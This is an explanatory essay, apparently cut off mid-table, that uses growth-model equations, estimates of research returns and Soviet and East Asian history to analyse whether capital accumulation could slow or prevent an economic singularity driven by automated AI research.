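# Can Capital Accumulation Prevent or Delay an Economic Growth Singularity Driven by Automated Research?

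## What is a growth singularity, and where does capital come into it?

A growth singularity is a finite date at which output or technology in an economic model becomes infinite. Most growth models have no such date. An economy that grows 3 percent a year eventually becomes enormous, but its output is finite in every year. Singularities appear in models where growth speeds up further growth. One source of this feedback is automated research, in which AI systems do the work of human researchers. Better technology yields more artificial researchers, which improve technology faster, and under some assumptions the model's technology becomes infinite at a calculable date.

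An economy needs capital as well as ideas. Capital includes factories, power stations, vehicles, buildings and computers, which people have to build before they can produce anything. Could the need to build capital prevent or delay a singularity?

The word "singularity" is used more loosely outside economics. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* quotes a 1958 tribute in which Stanislaw Ulam recalled talking with John von Neumann about "some essential singularity" in human history. It then lists nine meanings that later writers gave the term, including the arrival of superhuman intelligence and the point past which nobody can predict the future. Only one of the nine, infinite progress in finite time, matches the mathematical sense, and Sandberg notes that few people, if any, think it plausible as a forecast.

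### Three equations

The output equation gives what the economy produces in a year:

Y = A^σ K^α L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and A is technology, the ideas and methods that let people produce more from the same capital and labour. One percent more capital raises output by α percent, and one percent more technology raises it by σ percent. In this equation, α also equals the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020) puts that share at about a third through most of the developed world's modern history. The exponents on capital and labour add up to one, so doubling both capital and labour doubles output. Robert Solow made the same assumption in his 1956 article on the theory of economic growth, and pointed out that it amounts to ignoring any scarce input, such as land, that nobody can make more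 of.

The capital equation is a piece of bookkeeping:

dK/dt = sY − δK

Here dK/dt is the change in capital per year, s is the saving rate (the share of output the economy invests), and δ is the depreciation rate (the share of capital lost to wear each year).

The research equation gives the new technology that researchers add each year:

dA/dt = c K^b R^λ A^φ

R is research labour and c is a constant. The exponent b measures how much research depends on its own capital, such as laboratories and computers. The exponent λ is below one when researchers get in each other's way or duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ is positive if past discoveries make new ones easier, and negative if the easy discoveries have mostly been made. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, use all three equations in essentially this form.

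For most of history R was a number of people, which limited technology growth. A guest interviewed by Epoch AI, a research organisation, gave the intuition behind the standard model, which is that R&D isn't already very fast only because so few people do it. Automation changes what R stands for. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) explains that modellers now often treat AI research labour as computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. Efficiency is a kind of technology, so A feeds back into its own growth. Computing power comes from chips, which are capital. The revised edition of the review by Trammell and Korinek (2023) estimates that the world's stock of Nvidia chips in early 2026 would support about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as there are human researchers, if AI software were as capable and efficient as a human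 brain.

Capital is therefore used to make both goods and ideas. The saving rate sets the share of output invested in new capital, so technology that raises output also leads to more capital later.

### Why growth stops when technology stands still

A hypothetical economy produces 100 units a year and owns capital worth 300 units. It saves 25 percent of its output, 5 percent of its capital wears out each year, and α is one third.

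With technology and labour fixed, the economy at first invests 25 a year and loses 15 to wear, so capital grows by 10 a year, or 3.3 percent. Output grows a third as fast, at 1.1 percent. Wear rises in proportion to capital, but investment rises only in proportion to output, which grows more slowly. This is due to diminishing returns to capital, meaning that each additional machine adds less output when there are no new workers to run it and no new methods for using it. Output growth slows to 0.7 percent a year after ten years and 0.14 percent after fifty. Growth approaches zero as wear, δK, catches up with investment, sY. Capital then levels off at s/δ times output, or five times, and output levels off at about 129.

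This is the steady state of the Solow model, which consists of the output and capital equations with technology determined outside the model. If the same economy saved half its output instead of a quarter, it would become much richer, with capital settling at ten times output and output at about 183, but growth would still end at zero. In his Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After*, Solow (1987) concluded more generally that a permanent rise in saving lifts the level of output and speeds growth for a while, but the permanent growth rate of output per worker depends entirely on technological progress.

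Now let technology improve steadily, so that by itself it adds 2.2 percent to output every year. More output means more investment, and the extra capital adds something on top. In steady growth capital and output rise at the same rate, which makes the growth rate of output g_Y easy to find. Writing g_A for the growth rate of technology,

g_Y = σ g_A + α g_Y, so g_Y = σ g_A / (1 − α)

With these numbers, output grows 3.3 percent a year, of which 2.2 points come directly from technology and 1.1 from the additional capital that better technology makes possible. Capital stays at three times output indefinitely because each year's new methods offset diminishing returns. In this case, capital multiplies the growth from technology by 1/(1 − α), or 1.5.

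So steady technology growth gives steady output growth, and a singularity needs something stronger.

### Faster than exponential

Growth at a constant percentage rate is exponential. In superexponential growth, the percentage rate keeps rising without limit, but the quantity does not have to reach infinity at any date. The table shows three quantities that all start at 1 and initially grow 2 percent a year. The exponential one keeps that rate. The superexponential one has a growth rate that rises 2 percent a year. The singular one has a growth rate proportional to its own size (dA/dt = 0.02 A²), so its growth rate doubles whenever its size doubles.

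| Year | Exponential | Superexponential, no singularity | Singular |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 40 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 5 |
| 45 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 10 |
| 49 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 50 |
| 50 | 2.7 | 5.6 | infinite |
| 100 | 7.4 | 595 | no value |
| 150 | 20 | 194 million | no value |

A quantity can reach infinity in a finite time if each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 25 years, the next takes 12.5, then 6.25, and so on, and the intervals add up to 50 years. Ord describes an early version of this idea by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. If artificial researchers improve the computers they run on, each doubling of computer speed also doubles the speed of the researchers. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that takes six months, so the whole infinite series takes four years.

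For the first 25 years, the singular path and the merely superexponential one are almost identical. A statistician with noisy data could not tell 1.9 from 2. Ord argues that, without assuming that the growth of technology follows a simple power of its level, no finite stretch of data can settle, even in principle, whether a process will reach a singularity. For example, growth rates of 10, 20 and then 30 percent a month are superexponential, but if they kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the value would still be finite at every date.

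Aghion and colleagues make the same distinction between explosions. In their Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but output stays finite at every moment. In a Type II explosion, the only type that is a singularity in the strict sense, output becomes infinite in finite time.

Their example of Type I is an economy where machines can do every job in production. Production no longer needs labour, so α becomes one and capital stops running into diminishing returns. If each unit of capital in the invented economy initially produces a third of a unit of output a year, and technology improves 2 percent a year, output at first grows 5.3 percent a year. Some 35 years later, when technology has doubled, it grows 13.7 percent, and after another 35 years about 30 percent. Growth keeps rising, but output remains finite at every date. Type II can arise when machines take over research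 as well, if technology feeds back on itself strongly enough.

Futurists have not always made clear which type of singularity they meant. Aghion and colleagues read Vernor Vinge, who popularised the term, as predicting a Type II event and Ray Kurzweil as predicting Type I. That fits Ord's finding that Kurzweil doubted a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

### What an infinite value means

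In the 2020 version of their review, Trammell and Korinek say that basic physics rules out both a Type II explosion, in which output becomes infinite in finite time, and the eternal exponential growth that economists routinely put in their models. But they take seriously a path that resembles the explosive one for a while, until land, energy or some other limit that has not mattered lately begins to constrain growth. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise treats a strict singularity as physically impossible but a strong acceleration of growth as possible. Economists thus take a singularity in a model to mean that, by that date and probably sooner, something the equations leave out must take over.

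Some go further and treat a singularity as proof that a model is wrong. Sandberg cites work from 2007 that dismissed any model in which knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date. He replies that a highly simplified model need not hold for all time, since it can fit present and near-future growth well and stop being valid later.

In *Perspectives on Growth Theory* (1994), Solow himself used a singularity to argue against theories that had dropped diminishing returns to capital and needed returns to be exactly constant. He supposed instead that returns increase very slightly, so that 20 percent more capital gives a bit more than 21 percent more output. With a saving rate of a tenth and capital about equal to a year's output, he calculated, a country like France or Germany would reach infinite output in about 200 years. He said that such a calculation "should never be taken literally", but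 he thought it showed how fragile the theories were. In his example, capital accumulation produces the singularity without any new ideas. That cannot happen in the output equation above, where α is below one, so a singularity there has to involve technology.

The usefulness of a singular model before it breaks down depends on how far away the limits are. Ord argues that a model may hold for only a short time and still cover a very large range of growth. In the table, a model that failed five weeks before year 50 would have correctly described a 500-fold rise, most of it in the last few years. But if the limits arrived in year 40, the singular path would have reached only 5, compared with 3.4 for the superexponential path, and the infinity at year 50 would have been little use as a forecast. The equations do not include the limits, so they cannot be used to determine which case applies.

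### Two ways capital might hold growth back

People who doubt that automated research could produce explosive growth often point to capital, and they can mean two quite different things by it.

One argument, which applies the reasoning of the Solow model to a new setting, is that a growing capital stock slows growth through diminishing returns. Each additional machine adds less to output than the last, so growth should slow however it began. In the invented economy with fixed technology, an extra unit of capital adds about 11 percent of its value to yearly output at the start and less than 7 percent in the steady state.

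The other is that growth must wait because people build capital slowly. A design for a better factory produces nothing until someone builds the factory. Suppose that technology in the invented economy improves overnight, so that the same capital and labour yield ten times as much, and then stands still. Output jumps from 100 to 1,000, but capital is still 300. For capital to return to three times output, it would have to grow about 32-fold, which would raise output to about 3,160. Two thirds of the eventual gain therefore arrives only as capital is built, which takes about 26 years at a saving rate of 25 percent.

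Even so, output in this example rose tenfold on the first day because, under the output equation, workers can use new methods with whatever equipment they have. Under that equation, capital cannot prevent an explosion that comes from technology, though it can affect the path output takes. A stronger argument that capital delays growth needs extra assumptions, such as that new methods are useless without new machines, or that a plant takes years to finish however much its owners spend. The 2020 version of Trammell and Korinek's paper includes such an example. If technology makes only labour more productive, and labour and capital substitute poorly for each other, output can eventually grow no faster than the capital stock. They add that this limit lifts if researchers also make capital more productive.

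The two objections assume opposite conditions. Diminishing returns matter when capital is plentiful relative to output, as when the ratio of capital to output in the invented economy climbs from three towards five, while waiting for capital to accumulate matters when capital is scarce, as when the ratio drops overnight to 0.3. An economy cannot be in both conditions at once, so an argument that one condition holds is also an argument against the other.

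## When does automated research make technology explode by itself?

Both objections assume that technology is already exploding. Whether it would depends on the research equation. The simplest case to study is one where capital stays fixed, so that nobody builds any more laboratories or chips and only ideas improve. The term K^b is then just a number and can join the constant c, which leaves

dA/dt = c R^λ A^φ

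Charles Jones introduced an equation of this kind in 1995 to explain why decades of growth in the number of researchers had not made the economy grow faster.

If λ, the exponent for duplicated effort, is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers raises the flow of new technology by 68 percent. If φ, the exponent for past discoveries, is also 0.75, doubling the level of technology raises the flow by 68 percent too. Because the flow rises by less than the level, the percentage growth rate falls by 16 percent. When economists say that ideas get harder to find, they mean that φ is below one.

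### People doing the research

With a fixed number of human researchers, the growth rate of technology is

g_A = c R^λ A^(φ−1)

Since φ is below one, the exponent on A is negative, and growth slows as technology advances. Technology keeps improving without limit, but each percentage gain takes longer than the last. If φ is 0.75 and technology starts out growing 5 percent a year, its growth rate falls to 4 percent a year after twenty years and 3.3 percent after forty.

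To keep growth steady, a society has to keep adding researchers. In steady growth the extra researchers exactly offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, which gives

g_A = r g_R, where r = λ/(1 − φ)

Here g_R is the growth rate of research labour, and r is the return to research. With both exponents at 0.75, r is 3, so research labour growing 1 percent a year supports technology growth of 3 percent.

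### AI doing the research

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, so that research labour is computing power, C, times software efficiency, A. Computing power is capital and stays fixed, but the research keeps improving efficiency. With R = C·A, the research equation becomes

dA/dt = c (C·A)^λ A^φ = c C^λ A^(φ+λ)

Everything in front of A is constant. Writing the exponent as 1 + x gives the feedback strength:

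x = φ + λ − 1

The growth rate of technology is now proportional to A^x. If x is negative, growth still slows down, even though machines do all the research. If x is zero, growth is exponential. If x is positive, every advance raises the growth rate.

To find the path, divide both sides by A^(1+x) and add up the changes over time. If technology starts at A₀ and initially grows at the rate g₀, then

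A = A₀ / (1 − x g₀ t)^(1/x)

The bottom of this fraction reaches zero, and technology becomes infinite, when

t* = 1/(x g₀)

With both exponents at 0.75, x is 0.5. If technology initially grows 5 percent a year, the singularity comes after 1/(0.5 × 0.05) = 40 years. The table compares this case with one that has the same exponents but a fixed number of human researchers.

| Year | Technology, human research | Growth rate | Technology, automated research | Growth rate |
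|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 1 | 5% |
| 20 | 2.4 | 4.0% | 4 | 10% |
| 30 | 3.6 | 3.6% | 16 | 20% |
| 36 | 4.4 | 3.4% | 100 | 50% |
| 39 | 4.9 | 3.4% | 1,600 | 200% |
| 40 | 5.1 | 3.3% | infinite | infinite |

The date is very sensitive to both numbers in the formula. If x were 0.05, the singularity would be 400 years away. But automation might greatly increase research labour as soon as it arrives. A tenfold increase would multiply the initial growth rate by 10^0.75, or about 5.6, and shorten the wait from 40 years to about seven.

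*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that machines able to design better machines won't cause an intelligence explosion if the next improvement gets harder to find quickly enough. The mathematician I. J. Good had written in 1965 that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Under automation, research labour grows exactly as fast as software efficiency. If 1 percent growth in research labour supports more than 1 percent growth in efficiency, the loop speeds up, and if it supports less, it slows down. So x is positive exactly when the return to research, r, is above one.

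### Is the return to research above one?

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, published by Bloom, Jones and colleagues in 2020, provides the best-known evidence. They treated economic growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each, and found that productivity was falling almost everywhere they looked as the number of researchers rose. Doubling the density of computer chips, for example, came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

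For the United States as a whole, they measured technology by total factor productivity, the part of output that capital and labour don't explain. To count researchers, they divided spending on intellectual property by the wages of highly educated men. From 1948 to 2014, productivity grew 1.41 percent a year and research effort grew 5.15 percent. Assuming no duplicated effort (λ = 1), they put r at about 0.32, which makes φ and x both about −2.1. Because x is so far below zero, automating research would not set off an explosion in economy-wide technology.

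Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, fitted the research equation to the same series with random noise added and got a similar return, about 0.25. But they couldn't rule out that λ is zero, in which case this measure of research effort would have no effect on productivity. These data alone therefore don't establish that more researchers produced the growth. The two series rise so smoothly together that 67 years of data carry about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent observations would.

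There is also reason to expect AI researchers to do better than the human record suggests. As research expanded, it drew in less able people, a problem that a laboratory can avoid by running many copies of its best model. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by Ekerdt and Wu that corrects for this decline in ability and raises r to about 0.6, which is still below one.

The estimates for software are much higher. Erdil and his co-authors had their best data for Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test changes on a shared platform. They measured research input by the number of tests completed per day, and converted gains in playing strength into the computing power that each new version saved. For computer vision and three other fields, they had only one average rate of progress each, over periods of four to about twenty years, and combined it with a count of people publishing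 papers on the subject.

| Field | Return to research, r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| US productivity (if λ is above zero) | 0.25 | standard error 0.06 |
| Stockfish | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Logic solvers (SAT) | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

The ranges in the last four rows are 90 percent intervals. Only the interval for logic solvers (programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once) lies entirely above one, and it rests on the weakest data. To estimate the solvers' rate of progress, Erdil and colleagues combined the usual two-year doubling for hardware with a statement in another paper's abstract that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware. For Stockfish, dividing the growth of efficiency by the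 growth of testing gives a return of 2.4, nearly three times the figure from the full statistical model. The full model puts x at −0.08, but the uncertainty is large enough that the true value could be positive.

For AI itself, Trammell and Korinek draw on a 2025 review by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of language models, vision models and other fields. Eth and Davidson estimated that the computing power needed for many AI capabilities has roughly halved each year. The number of AI researchers has grown a little more slowly than this efficiency, which implies a return above one. The main weakness of this estimate is that laboratories also ran many more experiments on many more chips, so part of the progress credited to researchers may be due to the chips. If so, the return with fixed computing power is lower.

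Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, tried to correct for this. They lowered the return because computing power for experiments would be scarce, and raised it because AI researchers would become smarter as well as more numerous. Their adjusted estimate ranged from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and they put the chance that progress would accelerate after full automation at about 60 percent.

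That 60 percent is less informative than it seems, because it largely follows from the range Davidson and Houlden chose for r. They spread probability evenly over the logarithm of r, which with those endpoints puts 58 percent of it above one. If the lower endpoint were 0.2 instead of 0.4, the share would fall to 44 percent. They say themselves that guesswork heavily influenced their results. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue more broadly that experts can disagree so much because the empirical work so far has used flawed data and models.

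On its own, the return r determines only the sign of x. The size of x is λ(1 − 1/r), so the date also depends on λ, which is much harder to estimate. At Davidson and Houlden's median return, x can be at most 0.17, since λ is at most one. In their model, software efficiency improves about 3.2-fold a year before automation, and their median guess is that full automation would immediately make progress eight times faster. The formula then puts the singularity at least eight months away, which is soon for such weak feedback.

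They assume that software can become between a million and ten thousand trillion times more efficient before it reaches a ceiling, and they lower r as it gets closer. In their simulations, software alone has about a 60 percent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress at the recent pace into one year, and about a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten.

### AI software and the wider economy

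Software efficiency is much narrower than technology in the output equation, where technology includes farming, construction, medicine and every other method that raises output. The estimates of x are around zero for software and far below zero for the whole economy, so AI software might explode by itself while the rest of technology did not.

The rest of technology could still speed up enormously for a while before slowing down. Suppose a software explosion reached its ceiling after multiplying all research effort in the economy by a thousand. With Bloom and colleagues' exponents and prior productivity growth of 1.41 percent a year, productivity would be 3.4 times as high after one year and about seven times as high after ten. By then, growth would have dropped to 3.2 percent a year and would still be slowing. These estimates are generous, because they assume that the AI researchers duplicate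 no effort and need no extra equipment.

AI systems might not be able to supply much useful research in fields other than AI. Cunningham and his co-authors distinguish between narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI software, and broad ones, which raise output elsewhere. An AI system can try thousands of changes to a program and see at once which make it faster, but most work in the economy doesn't give such quick and clear answers. Cunningham and his co-authors cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Trammell and Korinek add that research may depend on information that only ordinary economic activity produces, in which case even a huge number of brilliant artificial researchers would run short of information to learn from.

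Computer hardware is an exception in the other direction. Trammell and Korinek calculate that chips have improved about five times as fast as the semiconductor research workforce has grown, so r would be about 5 if that workforce were the only input. Automating research might therefore make chip technology explode more easily than software. But a better chip design adds no computing power until someone manufactures the chips, so this feedback loop depends on capital.

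### How much AI speeds up AI research in 2026

AI laboratories now report that AI has large effects on their own work, and Cunningham and colleagues collect the figures. Anthropic's staff estimated that using Claude made them roughly four times as productive, according to the company's technical report on its model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic also reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In Anthropic's comparison of people and models on research decisions, Mythos Preview did better than the human researchers 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for the Claude models of 2025. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

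None of these figures measures how much faster AI is improving. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, and people are not good at judging their own productivity. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, but a 2025 experiment led by Joel Becker found that AI tools made experienced programmers less productive.

Cunningham and his co-authors tried to work out what the fourfold figure would mean if it were right. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The efficiency of AI algorithms has roughly tripled each year, and so have research staff and computing power for experiments, so they estimated the return to research at about one. Each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points to the index. The feedback can therefore sustain an acceleration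 without growth in staff or computing power if each additional point makes research at least 15 percent more productive.

Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, the index rose by 16 points. If AI went from adding nothing to research productivity to quadrupling it over the same period, each point corresponds to an increase of about 9 percent. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to make technology explode by itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

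In the equation R = C·A, a 1 percent gain in efficiency gives 1 percent more research labour, but on their figures it currently gives about 0.56 percent more. They put the return to research at about one, so even the full 1 percent would only raise x to zero.

This result could easily be wrong in either direction. The tripling of efficiency is a 2024 estimate, and a more recent one that they list, covering every stage of AI development, is tenfold a year. If only that figure changes, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, so 9 percent is enough. The average over 16 points could also hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, each of those was worth about 19 percent.

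But fourfold is very likely too high, as the authors say, and it applies only to labour, which is only part of research. If salaries make up a third of research costs, as one estimate they cite suggests, and the inputs combine as they do in the output equation, a fourfold gain in labour multiplies total research effort by only 1.6. Each point is then worth about 3 percent, which is too little even with the tenfold estimate.

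Some direct evidence suggests that AI agents doing research run into diminishing returns quickly. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible, and compared the cost with that of human work. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while people kept finding improvements at an estimated $2,500 per 1 percent of extra speed. This evidence covers one narrow task, and the published curve for the agents comes from a single run. Still, it suggests that, at least with current systems, adding more of the same AI labour does less than adding more people.

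Fast progress in AI doesn't show that x is positive, because more chips and more staff can produce it without feedback. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows this with a formal model and also derives the opposite case, in which the feedback becomes strong enough to amplify itself before anyone can see progress speeding up. The 40-year example shows how that can happen, because the growth rate rises only from 5 percent to 5.7 percent in the first five years even though x is 0.5 from the start.

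## Can a growing capital stock slow output growth while technology speeds up?

When automated research pushes x above zero, technology accelerates, but output growth can still fall for years, or even decades, if capital has been growing much faster than technology. Output growth then starts to rise, and at a constant saving rate it doesn't fall again while technology keeps accelerating.

### What moves the growth rate

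With labour fixed, the output equation splits growth into two parts:

g_Y = σ g_A + α g_K

Here g_K is the growth rate of capital. Dividing the capital equation by K gives

g_K = sY/K − δ

So when capital grows faster than output, Y/K falls and capital growth slows.

To find out how fast it slows, note that g_K + δ equals sY/K. At a constant saving rate, that quantity changes at the percentage rate g_Y − g_K. Substituting for g_Y gives

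dg_K/dt = (g_K + δ)(σ g_A − (1 − α) g_K)

The first bracket is positive in any economy that invests at all, so the second bracket decides the direction. Capital growth falls, and pulls output growth down with it, exactly when

g_K > σ g_A / (1 − α)

The right-hand side is the steady growth rate derived earlier, 3.3 percent a year in the invented economy. If capital is growing faster than this, it has outpaced technology, and output per unit of capital is falling. If capital is growing more slowly, its growth rate rises and adds to the acceleration of output.

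Technology pushes the other way. Its growth rate is proportional to A^x, so it rises by x g_A² a year. The change in output growth is therefore

dg_Y/dt = σ x g_A² + α (g_K + δ)(σ g_A − (1 − α) g_K)

The first term is always positive when x is. Output growth slows if the second term is negative and larger.

### A slowdown with accelerating technology

In this example, α = 1/3, σ = 1, δ = 5 percent and x = 1. Technology grows 1 percent a year at first, which puts its singularity in year 100. Capital grows 6 percent a year. A country whose technology had been growing at a steady 1 percent would reach this position if it raised its saving rate overnight from 20 to 34 percent.

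Output starts out growing 3 percent a year, with 1 point from technology and 2 from capital. Capital is growing 6 percent a year, which is four times the 1.5 percent threshold and too fast to last. Its growth rate falls by 0.11 × 0.03, or 0.33 points a year, and a third of that, 0.11 points, comes off output growth. Accelerating technology adds back 0.01 points. Output growth therefore drops by about 0.10 points in the first year, even though technology is on its way to infinity. The feedback would have to be 11 times as strong to prevent the drop.

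The table shows the path, and its last column is for an economy that has the same technology but only replaces its worn-out capital.

| Year | Technology growth | Capital growth | Threshold | Output growth | Output | Output if capital stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 6.0% | 1.5% | 3.0% | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.1% | 3.9% | 1.7% | 2.4% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 22 | 1.3% | 2.9% | 1.9% | 2.2% | 1.7 | 1.3 |
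| 40 | 1.7% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| 60 | 2.5% | 2.9% | 3.8% | 3.5% | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| 80 | 5.0% | 4.8% | 7.5% | 6.6% | 11.9 | 5 |
| 90 | 10% | 8.0% | 15% | 12.7% | 29 | 10 |
| 99 | 100% | 46% | 150% | 115% | 465 | 100 |

Output growth bottoms out at 2.24 percent in year 22. Capital growth is still falling then, but technology is accelerating enough to offset the decline. Capital growth starts to rise around year 40. Output growth doesn't return to its original 3 percent until about year 53, so an economist living through the first 50 years would see only a decline and a recovery. The singularity still occurs in year 100, because technological progress in this example doesn't depend on new capital.

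The reversal doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Capital growth falls as long as it is above the threshold, and the threshold rises without bound because it is a fixed multiple of technology growth, so the two must eventually meet. When they do, capital growth is momentarily constant while the threshold is still rising, so capital growth cannot get back above it.

The slowdown is also limited. Until the two rates meet, capital grows faster than σ g_A/(1 − α), so output does too. In the example, output growth therefore can never fall below 1.5 percent, the rate that the initial growth of technology would support by itself.

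Output growth slows at first only if technology starts out growing slowly. If technology grew 3 percent a year instead of 1, with capital still growing 6 percent, slowing capital growth would take about 0.04 percentage points a year off output growth and accelerating technology would add 0.09, so output growth would rise from the start. A sudden arrival of AI researchers could also remove the drag from capital altogether. In the earlier example, ten times as much research labour raised technology growth 5.6-fold. If technology were growing 1 percent a year, a jump of that size would lift the threshold from 1.5 to 8.4 percent, and capital growing 6 percent a year would immediately begin to speed up. Diminishing returns to capital can therefore keep the early part of an explosion from showing in output figures, but they have little effect on the later part.

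### Slower growth is not lower output

The growth rate of the economy with fixed capital rises every year, from 1 percent at the start to 1.3 percent in year 22, when growth in the economy that keeps investing reaches its low point. But the economy with fixed capital is poorer than the other at every date after the start. By year 22 its output has grown by 28 percent, compared with 72 percent in the other economy.

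More generally, extra capital always leaves output higher than it would otherwise have been. Writing k for K^(1−α), the capital equation becomes

dk/dt = (1 − α)(s A^σ L^(1−α) − δk)

If two economies have the same technology, labour and saving rate but one starts with more capital, subtracting one equation from the other cancels the identical terms in A, so the gap in k shrinks by (1 − α)δ a year. With the numbers above, that is 3.3 percent a year. The gap halves roughly every 21 years but never closes or changes sign, so at every date the economy with more capital grows more slowly and produces more.

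Trammell and Korinek give an extreme case in which technology stands still and capital never wears out. Under this output equation, accumulation alone could then raise output without limit while the growth rate fell to zero.

People have to consume less at first to build up the extra capital. If the investing economy saves 34 percent of its output, its consumption stays below that of the fixed-capital economy for about 21 years. This initial loss of consumption comes from saving, and it would be no smaller if growth had not slowed.

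So diminishing returns are a sound reason to expect growth to slow after an investment boom, but no reason to think that output would have been higher, or would have exploded sooner, with less capital.

### The Soviet Union

Economies that grew by raising investment offer some evidence of how large such slowdowns can be. *The Myth of Asia's Miracle* (Krugman, 1994) uses the Soviet Union as its historical example. Soviet growth in the 1950s was rapid enough to frighten many Western observers.

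The figures below, in percent per year, are from *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy* (Allen, 2001), which reproduces them from earlier work. Productivity is again the part of output growth left unexplained, here after accounting for land as well as capital and labour.

| Period | Output | Capital | Labour | Productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–60 | 5.7 | 9.5 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 1960–70 | 5.2 | 8.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
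| 1970–75 | 3.7 | 7.9 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| 1975–80 | 2.6 | 6.8 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| 1980–85 | 2.0 | 6.3 | 0.7 | −0.5 |

Soviet capital grew faster than output in every period, and capital per unit of output rose about 3.4-fold over the 35 years. Capital growth would have collapsed much sooner at a constant saving rate, but planners raised investment from 22 percent of output in 1950 to 35 percent in 1989.

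If α is one third, the fall in capital growth from 9.5 to 6.3 percent accounts for only about 1.1 of the 3.7 percentage points that Soviet output growth lost. The fall in measured productivity growth accounts for 2.1 points. On this reading, the slowdown came mainly from failures in Soviet technology and management, and diminishing returns played a smaller part.

Easterly and Fischer (1995), in *The Soviet Economic Decline*, reached the opposite conclusion. They found that productivity growth was roughly constant from 1950 to 1987 and that the falling marginal product of capital, the output gained from one more unit of it, explained the decline. The two readings differ over the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. The output equation sets it at one. Martin Weitzman had estimated it at about 0.4 for the Soviet Union in 1970, and Easterly and Fischer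 also found a low value. If machines replace workers that poorly, the exponent on capital falls below a third as machines accumulate, and the gain from building more shrinks with it.

This account fits the broad facts well. Allen put Weitzman's estimates and actual Soviet investment rates into a Solow model with constant technology. The model's output per head in 1989 was within 10 percent of the real figure. Allen still did not believe the account, mainly because of Japan. Japan and the Soviet Union both raised investment to more than a third of output. Japan was poorer in 1950, at $1,873 per head against $2,834, but by 1989 it had reached $17,757 and the Soviet Union only $7,078. Evidence from Japan and other rich market economies puts the elasticity at one or higher, and Allen saw no good reason why it should have been so much harder to substitute machines for workers in the Soviet Union.

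His own explanation is that planners wasted the investment. They spent heavily on refitting old factories and on Siberian mines and oil fields to replace exhausted ones further west. In iron and steel, capital grew 55 percent between 1975 and 1985, while employment grew 9 percent and output 10 percent. The usual statistical method assumes that producers keep their costs down, so this sort of waste can easily show up in its results as diminishing returns.

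Beare found an error in Easterly and Fischer's estimates of a low elasticity and reported in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited* (2008) that correcting the error changed the results substantially. Easterly and Fischer accepted the criticism in *Reply to Brendan Beare* (2008) but said that a modified version of their model still gave a low elasticity.

Krugman notes that Japanese growth also fell sharply, from 8.9 percent a year in 1963–73 to 3.7 percent in 1973–92, so the contrast with the Soviet Union is weaker than it looks. Diminishing returns may well have contributed to both slowdowns. But Soviet technology was not speeding up in any of these readings, so the Soviet case shows at most how much diminishing returns to capital can slow growth when technology does little to offset them.

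### East Asia

Krugman was mainly arguing against the belief that Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and Hong Kong had discovered a new way to grow. He relied on *The Tyranny of Numbers* (Young 1994), which reconstructed the four economies' capital and labour from censuses and national accounts. In Singapore, the most striking case, investment rose from 11 percent of output in 1960 to 47 percent in 1984. From 1966 to 1990, capital grew 11.5 percent a year while output grew 8.5 percent. Growth in capital and labour accounted for all of the growth in output, and Young estimated productivity growth at −0.3 percent a year. Krugman concluded that growth would have to slow, because a country that already invests 40 percent of its output cannot plausibly raise that to 70 percent.

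Young's tables also include periods closer to the worked example, in which output growth fell while productivity growth rose. The next table splits each change in output growth into its parts, using his estimates of capital's and labour's shares of income. The figures for South Korea and Taiwan leave out agriculture.

| Economy | Output growth | Change | From capital | From labour | From productivity |
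|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 1975–80 to 1980–85 | 9.4% to 8.7% | −0.7 | −2.8 | −0.2 | +2.3 |
| Taiwan, 1970s to 1980s | 10.6% to 8.0% | −2.6 | −1.7 | −2.4 | +1.5 |
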